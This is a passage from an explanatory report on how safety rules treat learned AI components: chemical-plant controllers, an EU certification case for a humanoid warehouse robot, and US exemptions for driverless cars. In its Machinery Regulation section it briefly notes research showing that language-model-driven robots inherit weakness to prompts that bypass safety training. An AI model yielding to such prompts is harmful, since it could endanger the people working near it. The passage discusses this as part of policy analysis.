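Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, uses the first arrangement at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and decide what to do. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard arrived in late 2024. The company's own researchers compared steam use before and after, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the fall.

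AI can also warn operators before an alarm sounds. TotalEnergies is piloting a Honeywell system at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that processes heavy oil residues. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. Those five correct forecasts are hard to judge without a count of false warnings, since operators soon learn to ignore a system that often gives them.

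Braband and Schäbe write that assistance systems normally need no safety integrity level (SIL) if a human can always override them. To do so, the operator needs enough time to act and a reason to doubt the advice, and someone who has followed good advice for years may have lost the habit of checking it.

When a learned model sets targets, the operator is no longer involved in each decision, but the conventional controls stay in place. Most plants use PID controllers, which adjust a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off, and how fast it is changing. Many also have advanced process control, in which a mathematical model calculates better targets for the PID controllers. A learned model can calculate these targets instead, and engineers can restrict them, for example to between 145 and 155 °C at the reactor. Evonik is developing a way to send its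 models' results to the plant controls automatically, which would move its system from giving advice towards setting targets.

### Direct control

In early 2022, Yokogawa gave a learned model direct control of valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. On one distillation column, operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID and advanced process control had not balanced the two aims.

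The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a high score. They trained the program on a simulator because practising on a real column could ruin the product or endanger the staff. Engineers then compared its decisions with past operating data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The program controlled the valves itself only after these checks, and it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover.

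ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. In Yokogawa (2023), the two companies reported that it had coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year. The same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller.

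Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told a Yokogawa customer conference that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) still work, and operators can switch it off.

Four years, or about 35,000 hours, is a long trial for a learned controller but too short to qualify it as a safety function. If the controller had caused no dangerous failure in that time, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence that it causes one less than once every 1.3 years or so, on average. Showing that it met even SIL 1 for continuous use would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The plant can use the controller without showing this because the other layers are there to deal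 with a much higher failure rate.

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several learned controllers were jointly running a larger process, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses liquids called amines to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial cuts of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The companies again trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in stages and left the plant's interlocks intact, as Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes.

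Vendors have larger plans. In June 2026 Honeywell announced a product for "autonomous control room operations" at Borouge International, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). This announcement is weaker evidence than the record at Yokkaichi, and that record also comes from companies with a product or project to promote.

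### What binds a plant owner

IEC 61511 is a voluntary standard, but safety law gives it some force. In the United States, the federal process-safety rule makes employers who handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice. An employer who ignored IEC 61511 would have to defend some other practice. The employer must also assess changes to the process before making them, which would include letting a learned controller operate a valve. Unlike type approval for cars, the rule doesn't require an outside authority to approve the controller first.

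The most detailed official guidance on AI in such plants is voluntary. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They accept smaller predictive models closer to the machinery, and note that some modern controllers already run them to detect anomalies.

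For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies want a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want the plant to be able to switch to conventional automation or manual control. ENEOS meets the second condition. Its operators can stop the controller but don't approve each valve movement, so human oversight there is probably looser than the agencies would like.

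To guard against hackers, the agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the network. This suits a system that only gives advice. But a learned controller has to send commands back to the valves, so the owner must either run it inside the plant's network or protect the connection that carries the commands.

In the EU, the AI Act will add binding duties for some owners. The Act classes AI as high-risk when the AI serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, as did the 2021 draft that Sovrano and Masetti studied. AI in a chemical plant does not fall into this category merely because the plant's processes are dangerous.

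### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have less freedom to decide for themselves. An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its operator must apply to amend that licence before making a change that would more than minimally raise the likelihood of an accident. To add a learned component to a safety system, the operator would have to show that the change stayed below this threshold or persuade the NRC to approve it.

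Regulators have so far mostly published principles for AI rather than new requirements. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranks uses by autonomy, from models that inform a human decision to machines that act without human intervention. The NRC expects to scrutinize uses more closely as autonomy increases. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators jointly advised developers to consider how autonomous an AI system is and what would happen if it failed. Under either approach, a model that helps plan maintenance should receive far less scrutiny than one that could shut down a reactor.

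Sovrano and Masetti go further and say that IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear safety software, bans AI at high integrity levels, though "bans" may be too strong. They also say that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI, although its wording, "not recommended", allows a justified exception. But a nuclear operator would need a very good reason to seek one, since conventional shutdown systems already work.

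### Are the rules the main obstacle?

Sovrano and Masetti argue that conservative standards have held back useful AI in industry for decades. Their examples include predicting nuisance alarms and diagnosing the health of a chemical plant. Neither task requires a learned model to shut anything down, and the pilot at Port Arthur does something similar under the existing standards. They also expected IEC 61508 to be harmonised with EU law or replaced by 2024, which would make it easier to use AI. The new edition still isn't out, but learned control has been running at Yokkaichi since 2022.

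Learned control of whole processes is still rare enough that each new case makes news, partly because owners are cautious. Sakura said ENEOS did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked well. The company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment and had useful data, and it found one column. At a plant where conventional controllers already hold every temperature steady, a learned controller may save too little to justify building a simulator and spending months on checks.

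Poor data is a further obstacle. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the Romanian refinery until recently kept its alarm and event records for only four or five days. That is too short a history to train a model to recognise rare disturbances. Longer records help only up to a point, because a well-run plant spends most of its time in a narrow range of conditions. Evonik simulated its training data because past operating data cover only a fraction of the plant's possible states. CISA and its partners add that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and enough computing power.

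Petromidia also shows that owners have cheaper ways to improve a plant. It produced more than 2 million alarms a month until its engineers used conventional monitoring software to find the faulty and redundant ones, and cut the total to below 50,000. An owner with that many useless alarms has good reason to fix them before buying a model to interpret them.

People who sell industrial AI mention similar difficulties. In S&P Global's *How can AI be scaled effectively in chemical manufacturing operations?* (2026), Dan Jeavons, president of the AI developer Applied Computing and a former Shell executive, discussed the need to tune models for industrial use and make workers comfortable with them. A vendor frustrated by regulation would have an incentive to complain about it, so his emphasis on these difficulties is mild evidence that they come first.

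This evidence is biased because companies talk about the projects that worked. An owner who dropped a learned controller after a discouraging meeting with a safety assessor would probably not describe it at a conference. CISA and its partners do list regulatory compliance among the key challenges, partly because auditors may want an explanation for each decision and a learned model may not provide one. Some of the owners' caution may also come from the rules, since an accident would lead to questions about whether the plant had followed accepted practice.

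Even so, outside shutdown systems and nuclear plants, the rules are probably a smaller obstacle than cost, data and caution. The new edition of IEC 61508 will be a partial test of this. If it makes learned safety functions easier to certify, some may appear in shutdown systems, especially for hazards that only a camera can detect. It should have much less effect on learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, which never needed certification under the old edition.

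## What must a learning robot pass before it works near people?

A robot that carries boxes beside warehouse workers has fewer layers of protection than a chemical plant, where a shutdown system and a relief valve can back up a learned controller. If the robot walks on two legs, cutting its power creates a new danger, because it can fall on someone.

Suppose a company wants to sell European warehouses a humanoid robot with two arms and two legs, 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kilograms. One neural network detects people, and another, trained in simulation, keeps the robot upright. From 20 January 2027, the main law the company must satisfy will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive.

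### From risk assessment to CE mark

The company starts with a risk assessment. It defines what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It lists the hazards, such as the robot falling on a worker, dropping a box, crushing a hand or restarting unexpectedly, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. It then reduces the risks in the usual order, starting with safer design.

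The list must also cover deliberate attacks, because control systems have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. Some attacks might consist only of words. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of policy on AI systems that act in the physical world, cites research showing that robots run by language models inherit those models' weakness to prompts that bypass safety training.

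The Regulation adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must record data about its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The task limit could matter more for a humanoid than for an ordinary robot arm, because much of a humanoid's commercial appeal is that customers can give it new jobs. Its manufacturer can define the task broadly, but must then assess more hazards.

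The robot also counts as autonomous mobile machinery. It must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or sensors around the edge, or carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby. If the risk assessment requires it, the company must do both. A supervisor must be able to monitor and stop the robot remotely, and the robot must not run while this function is off. A company could therefore avoid needing a learned person detector by putting its humanoid behind a fence. But the robot would then lose much of its advantage over conventional machines, the ability to work in aisles designed for people.

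The company next looks for harmonised standards, which would give it a presumption of conformity. The old directive has about 800. In April 2026, reviewers were checking around 670 standards for use under the new law, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting with member states and industry. The Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard falls short of new requirements, such as those on AI. France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, conflicts with the Regulation because it allows alternatives where physical guards are impractical. This dispute could affect humanoid robots, because their moving arms are hard to fence off.

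If the standards don't cover a requirement, the company must find its own way to show that it complies. The company puts the evidence in a technical file, which it must keep for at least ten years. Authorities can ask for source code in the file if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The program that runs the robot's person detector fits this definition, but the trained parameters that determine whether the robot detects a crouching worker do not.

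If the law requires a notified body, the company can choose among three procedures. The body can examine a sample design, and the company then checks that its production matches that design. The body can also approve the company's whole quality system or verify each robot individually. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number.

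The company can't avoid these steps by using the robots only in its own warehouses, because a business that builds machines for its own use counts as their manufacturer. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories. A developer can therefore train a robot in a laboratory before it has a CE mark, but probably can't collect data from the same robot in a working warehouse.

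### Does a frozen model need an outside assessor?

The Regulation requires a notified body to take part in the assessment of anything listed in Part A of its Annex I. For anything in Part B, the manufacturer may do the assessment alone if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The manufacturer of an unlisted machine always does the assessment alone.

Neither list mentions humanoids. Part A has six categories, and four of them are conventional hardware such as vehicle lifts. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, describes the fifth as safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The sixth covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the assessor examines only the learning system, and the machine needs no second assessment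 if the company bought a component that had already passed.

A person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly belongs in Part A. But developers often train a network and freeze its parameters before installing it, and it is unclear whether such a network counts as "self-evolving".

The ordinary meaning of the Regulation's words suggests that its rules on third-party assessment don't cover a network with fixed parameters. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union wrote that those rules should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving". Elsewhere the Regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve after sale. A network with fixed parameters has no such phase once it is in use.

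However, the same recital describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the network's behaviour. Another recital cites opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network shares both traits with one that is still learning. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* takes a broader view, in which a model with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if its developers trained it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification services and would gain from this reading, but the recitals give it some support.

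The table shows how much depends on the answer.

| Where the person detector comes from | Keeps learning in use | Frozen, narrow reading | Frozen, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought as a separate component | Supplier needs a notified body | Supplier needs one unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements | Supplier needs a notified body |
| Built in by the robot's maker | Maker needs a notified body for that system | Maker assesses it alone | Maker needs a notified body for that system |

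Under the narrow reading, a supplier that sells a frozen detector separately will probably still need a notified body for now, because devices that detect people are in Part B and existing standards cover AI only partly. But a robot maker that builds the same detector into its own machine needs no outside assessor. There is no obvious safety reason for this difference.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but a manufacturer who relied on it would take a legal risk. Official guidance may reduce that risk. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a company that sells compliance software, reports that by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters of its guide. None covered AI safety functions, and the group writing the guide had not fully approved its drafts on that topic. The guide will not be binding. When the expert group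 discussed an ambiguity about seat belts in April, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text.

The Commission could also add humanoids to Part A. It would first have to find that they pose a serious potential risk and meet one of four further conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards. It has commissioned a study of machinery accidents, but it will probably learn little from past accidents about a machine that few workplaces have used.

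### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting the power puts most industrial robots in a safe state. When a robot arm loses power, brakes clamp its joints, and the arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so it falls when they lose power.

A rough calculation shows the danger. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that pivots at its feet. If all the energy of the fall goes into rotation, its head hits the floor at

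v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres per second,

or about 25 kilometres per hour. If the robot was leaning by 5 degrees when it lost power, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds. The knees and hips of a real robot would fold, so it would probably land less hard and closer to where it stood. But it weighs 70 kilograms and may be holding a box.

Instead of cutting the power at once, engineers could have the robot kneel before it switches off, or stand still and keep balancing. Either way, its balance controller has to work during the emergency, which makes the controller part of a safety function. If the controller is learned, engineers again face the certification problem that a runtime monitor was supposed to avoid. A simple monitor can still limit the robot's speed or stop its arms, but it can't safely switch off the balance controller unless something else prevents a fall or keeps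 people away.

The required reliability could be high. Suppose the assessor wanted the balance controller to meet SIL 2, which allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. If every fall counted as dangerous, a robot that fell once in 1,000 hours would fail 1,000 times too often, though many falls would hurt nobody. The company could ask for a lower target by keeping people a few metres away, but then the robot would no longer be working beside them.

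The Machinery Regulation gives designers some flexibility in how a machine stops. A normal stop must end by cutting power to the motors, but an "operational stop" may leave the power on if the machine monitors that it remains stopped. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, which could include kneeling. These rules do not apply to travel, which has its own requirements for slowing and braking.

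Two other requirements are harder to meet. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and a loss of power must not create a hazard. A humanoid whose battery fails in mid-step could breach both. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible, but an assessor might argue that a wide, wheeled base would solve the problem.

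The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, gives little help with falls. Its 2025 edition covers risk assessment, safety and stopping functions, and limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person. But it deals mainly with robot arms, which don't fall over when they stop. The humanoid's maker can use it for the arms and hands but needs something else for the legs.

ISO 25785-1, due around May 2028, is intended to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which stay upright only while their control system works, whether they have legs or wheels. Its drafters still have to decide what counts as a safe stop for such a robot. Until they do, each manufacturer must persuade its own customers and assessors that its robot stops safely. Publication won't immediately settle the matter in the EU, because the Official Journal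 would still have to list the standard.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The humanoid's maker also expected to have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, in addition to those in the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's list of product laws where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Act still determines which AI components in machines are high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation will contain the detailed requirements for them.

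The Commission has to write those requirements in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament or the Council can block. The rules must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by two more, so the Commission should finish by about the end of March 2028 to be safe. Manufacturers would then have only a few months to adapt to the final text.

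Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements apply from January 2027. For high-risk AI, a manufacturer can also follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding requirements for machinery. This will help only once those standards exist, and the EU gave delays in preparing them as a reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows policy on occupational risks, noted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026) that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation either.

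The question about frozen models also affects whether the new AI requirements apply, because AI in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a robot with a built-in frozen detector would avoid both assessment by a notified body and those requirements.

Manufacturers have a good case for the change. Without it, a company might have had to assess its AI component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP expects that in principle one assessment will now be enough. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, with fewer people to do the paperwork. Perlo and colleagues, who want stronger rules for robots, also called the overlap "confusing and tangled". Their example of a contradiction is weak, though, because a company that keeps its safety data for a year satisfies both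 the Machinery Regulation, which requires one year, and the AI Act, which requires at least six months.

Under the AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. This duty no longer applies to AI in machinery, and it is not among the provisions that the Commission has to copy, so trade unions have grounds to object. The Machinery Regulation is addressed mainly to manufacturers, so it can't easily replace the duty. EUROGIP writes that the legislators wanted to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect will depend on the delegated acts, which have not been published yet.

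Part of the loss may be small in practice, since older EU workplace law already requires employers to consult workers about the safety consequences of new technology. The uncertainty about the delegated acts is a stronger objection. If the Commission adopts weak requirements or acts late, workers will have less protection than the AI Act would have given them.

### The United States and China

In the United States, a warehouse can use the same humanoid without comparable approval. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, regulates employers and has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as the one on guarding moving machine parts. A 1970 law also gives employers a "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm.

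Voluntary standards help show which hazards the industry recognises and how it addresses them, so a careful warehouse owner will ask whether a robot meets the American version of ISO 10218. However, employers generally may use electrical equipment only if it has been approved, usually by a recognised testing laboratory. The tests for this approval mainly cover electric shock and fire, so they would reveal little about whether a neural network detects people.

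Under this system, a manufacturer can start with one willing customer and gather evidence in a fenced area. But the employer has to judge the safety of a machine it did not design. The lack of a standard for balancing robots can also cause delay in the United States if customers insist on one.

Perlo and colleagues think robots outside workplaces could come under something like a proposed federal programme for driverless cars, in which manufacturers would share details of how their vehicles work and how they oversee them. But they find it unclear which American regulator would be in charge.

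China is moving towards mandatory standards, though its latest proposal is mostly about ethics and privacy. In December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it would seek public comment on developing a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Global Times (2026) reports that robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they were switched on, and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. The standard would also require informed consent on privacy and a tamper-proof identifier for each robot. Global Times mentions no limit on how often a robot may fall and no test of how well it detects people.

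The rules on emotional attachment would have little effect on a humanoid that only carries boxes, but its maker would have to meet those on data and identification. Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and a ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the full year. Large-scale production has evidently been possible without a mandatory ethics standard. These figures don't measure how many robots work near people, so they are poor evidence about how safety rules affect use in warehouses.

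China has announced that from 29 December 2026 exporters will need licences to ship certain legged robots, joints and software, because of their possible military uses. A European warehouse that orders a Chinese humanoid might therefore have to wait for an export licence as well as a CE mark.

### Do the rules leave gaps?

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules are too weak for learning robots. A driverless car mostly stays on roads, so a regulator can describe the conditions it has to handle. A general-purpose robot might enter homes, shops and schools, and regulators have no established way to certify it for such a range of places. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate these robots. They also say few reliable tests of robot safety exist.

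They also find the rules on monitoring after sale unclear. The Machinery Regulation requires that a robot can be corrected at all times, but this could mean taking control in real time or sending a software update later. The difference matters for the humanoid because a later update can't stop it when it is about to hit a worker. The Regulation also does not specify who should monitor the robot to see when it needs correcting.

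Perlo and colleagues are right to doubt that the laboratories are ready to assess learning robots, because many functional-safety methods fit learned components badly. The criticism is still partly unfair, since functional-safety assessors have examined software and electronics for decades. The problem is smaller for a warehouse humanoid than for one in a home, because a warehouse operator can limit the robot's tasks, train the people around it and mark off areas where they should not walk, while a family with small children can do much less.

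Perlo and colleagues want governments to require robots to pass safety evaluations and obtain certification before public use. They also recommend research into better tests, and industry-led standards that could offer guidance before legislation arrives. Doing the research first would be sensible. If governments made certification compulsory before good tests existed, more manufacturers would, like the humanoid maker, have to prove that a robot is safe without an agreed way of doing so. Small companies would probably suffer most, because they can least afford a long argument with an assessor over what counts as evidence.

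## How have vehicle rules held back driverless cars and trucks?

Driverless cars reached the public before humanoid robots did, so the effects of pre-deployment rules are easier to see in their case. In the United States, the rules delayed some vehicles for years and others hardly at all, depending more on whether the vehicle had a steering wheel than on how well it drove.

### Who regulates what

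The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for brakes, lights, mirrors, airbags and other vehicle equipment. NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) explains that a manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle, or put it into interstate commerce, unless it meets every applicable standard. The states regulate how vehicles are used, which includes licensing drivers, registering cars, writing traffic law and deciding whether a car may travel with nobody at the wheel. California requires several special permits for driverless cars, while Texas required none for years before a 2025 law introduced a state authorisation.

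No federal standard tests how well a vehicle drives. The brake standard, number 135, requires a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour to be able to stop within 70 metres, but doesn't test whether the car brakes when a child runs into the road. When NHTSA proposed changing the standard for driverless cars in June 2026, it called whether a car would brake in such a situation "an independent question", according to a review by the law firm Covington (2026).

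This division worked while people did the driving, because the states tested them. When a learned component drives, the states can still demand evidence of its skill before issuing a permit, but they have no national test to apply. Such a test is hard to write because federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective. Two laboratories measuring the same car's stopping distance should get nearly the same answer, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether the car gave a cyclist enough room.

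In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first standards on automated driving (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The law firm Sidley says the planned rule is at the "pre-rule stage", with no proposal imminent. A binding standard therefore seems unlikely before 2029.

NHTSA can still investigate crashes and require recalls after a car is on the road, and companies must report certain crashes to it. Covington reports that in May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into the driverless-car developer Avride after crashes in Texas in which the software had trouble changing lanes or responding to other vehicles.

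### What a steering wheel is worth

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, fits its sensors and computers to existing car models. Its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the federal standards even with nobody in the driver's seat. A fully self-driving vehicle needs no NHTSA approval if it has the required human controls (Shepardson, *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews*, 2025). By August 2026, Waymo offered paid rides in more than 10 major cities (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval*, 2026).

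Amazon's Zoox builds a car with two rows of seats facing each other and no driver's position. It can't meet the brake standard, which requires a foot pedal. Other standards assume that someone needs to see through the windscreen or look in a mirror. Zoox could perhaps have added a wheel and pedals that nobody needed, but they would have taken up space and could be dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a passenger might press a brake pedal by accident or on purpose.

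Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, has said it makes no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no human will drive. DeMattia disagrees in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, because driverless cars sometimes block fire engines and ambulances, and a firefighter could move a car that had a steering wheel. The worry is reasonable, since Zoox instead sends its own staff to take control of a stranded car, and a fire crew may not have time to wait. But a regulator could address it by requiring some way for emergency crews to move the car, which needn't be a steering wheel.

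### GM's petitions

A company can ask NHTSA for an exemption from the standards. A general exemption, one of the two main kinds, allows commercial use of up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. To grant one, NHTSA has to publish the application, invite comments, and find that the exemption is in the public interest and meets one of four legal grounds. One ground, which Zoox later used, is that complying with the standards would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies.

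A special exemption for research and demonstrations is quicker to get, but for years NHTSA gave it only to imported vehicles. NHTSA exempted more than 460 of them from 2016 to 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Companies that built unconventional cars in America were therefore worse off than those that imported them. NHTSA opened the exemption to American-built vehicles in April 2025.

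General Motors twice sought permission to deploy driverless vehicles commercially. In 2018 it asked to deploy cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, but it withdrew the request in 2020. It applied again in 2022, this time for the Origin, a shuttle-like vehicle designed for its driverless-taxi business, Cruise. NHTSA's *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* lists six standards from which GM wanted to be exempt. NHTSA still had not acted on the petition when GM put the Origin on hold indefinitely in July 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024). GM withdrew the petition that October.

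Cruise could still run a driverless taxi service during this time, using Chevrolet Bolts, which had ordinary controls and so needed no federal exemption. It carried paying passengers in San Francisco from 2022, but it could not put the Origin into commercial service. The federal rules therefore held back the roomier Origin more than they held back the software, which could learn from driving the Bolts.

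It is harder to say how much the missing exemption contributed to the Origin's end. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told shareholders in July 2024 that switching to a new version of the Bolt dealt with regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's design and would cost much less per vehicle. But by then Cruise had had a serious crash, dismissed many of its leaders and laid off more than a quarter of its employees. The crash, in October 2023, gave NHTSA good reason to hesitate even if it had been ready to approve the petition, though its failure to decide before then is harder to excuse.

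Even before the crash, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) had given NHTSA reasons for caution in its comments on the petition. It described driverless cars disrupting its streets and said it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards they caused. It wanted NHTSA to make such data a condition of any exemption. NHTSA could have granted a small exemption on those terms, which would have produced some of the missing evidence.

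Ford filed a petition in July 2021 and withdrew it in 2023. By then it had closed Argo AI, its self-driving venture, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how much the rules held the company back. Shepardson reports that carmakers were frustrated by NHTSA's slow reviews in general.

NHTSA has since given two reasons why its exemption reviews were slow. It used to write one set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which was difficult when the vehicle's software and operating area kept changing. It also had to repeatedly ask applicants for more information. In June 2025 it announced that it would instead base an exemption's first conditions on what the vehicle could already do, and that it could change them later.

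### Zoox's exemption

Zoox first tried to avoid needing an exemption by certifying in July 2022 that its car met all the federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December 2024 it reported several apparent failures to comply, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had certified the cars in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. As this episode shows, self-certifying a new design avoids the wait for approval, but a company can then build a fleet based on a reading of the rules that the regulator later rejects.

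Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption in June 2025, and NHTSA (2025) granted it in a letter dated 4 August. Zoox could carry members of the public but not charge fares. The exemption covered only listed cars, and at first no more than 50 could operate at once. To exceed that number, Zoox had to submit a month of data and meet the agency. The cars could use roads with speed limits of up to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 in the county around Las Vegas, but not in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke. To change a route or another operating condition, Zoox had to ask and allow at least 45 days for an answer. When NHTSA granted the exemption, it also closed its investigation, and Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that its cars met the standards.

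Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025. NHTSA asked further questions, published the application for comment in March 2026, and announced its decision on 30 July. The process took a little over eleven months, which is slow for a technology company, but GM's second petition had gone more than two years without a decision.

The grant runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year. It started charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, but rides in San Francisco stayed free because a federal exemption does not replace state permits, as the law firm Hunton (2026) notes.

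The conditions, described in Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026), cover many things the federal standards leave out. Trained remote assistants must always be available, and the cars may not operate in bad weather. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report each month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order every car to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk. According to Carscoops (2026), the remote staff must be in the United States, and Zoox must publish a map of where its cars operate.

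Zoox's driving software gets close federal supervision because the car has no steering wheel. Waymo's software does the same job, but its cars have steering wheels, so Waymo doesn't have to meet the federal conditions that Zoox does. Waymo still has to report crashes and recall defective vehicles, and it may need state permits. But if the concern is bad driving, the presence of a steering wheel is a poor basis for deciding which cars to supervise. NHTSA says Zoox's reporting conditions are meant to help the agency develop a national standard.

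The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year has probably not constrained Zoox yet. The company had 105 vehicles on public roads in July 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. But the cap can discourage investment long before a company reaches it. A conventional car factory may make more than 100,000 vehicles a year and spread its tooling and design costs over all of them. A manufacturer limited to 2,500 a year, under a permission that expires in two years, has to recover those costs from far fewer cars. Hunton therefore sees exemptions as a way to demonstrate a vehicle, with limited scope for expanding production.

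Zoox gained a good deal of road experience before the grant by carrying passengers for free in four cities, and by August 2026 it had served more than half a million riders. The federal rules mainly cost it fares and made it harder to expand its fleet. Zoox may also have had its own reasons for caution, since it had issued several software recalls in two years. The latest, in July 2026, came after one of its cars struggled to detect heavy smoke at an emergency scene, as Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to launch paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reports.

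### Changing the standards themselves

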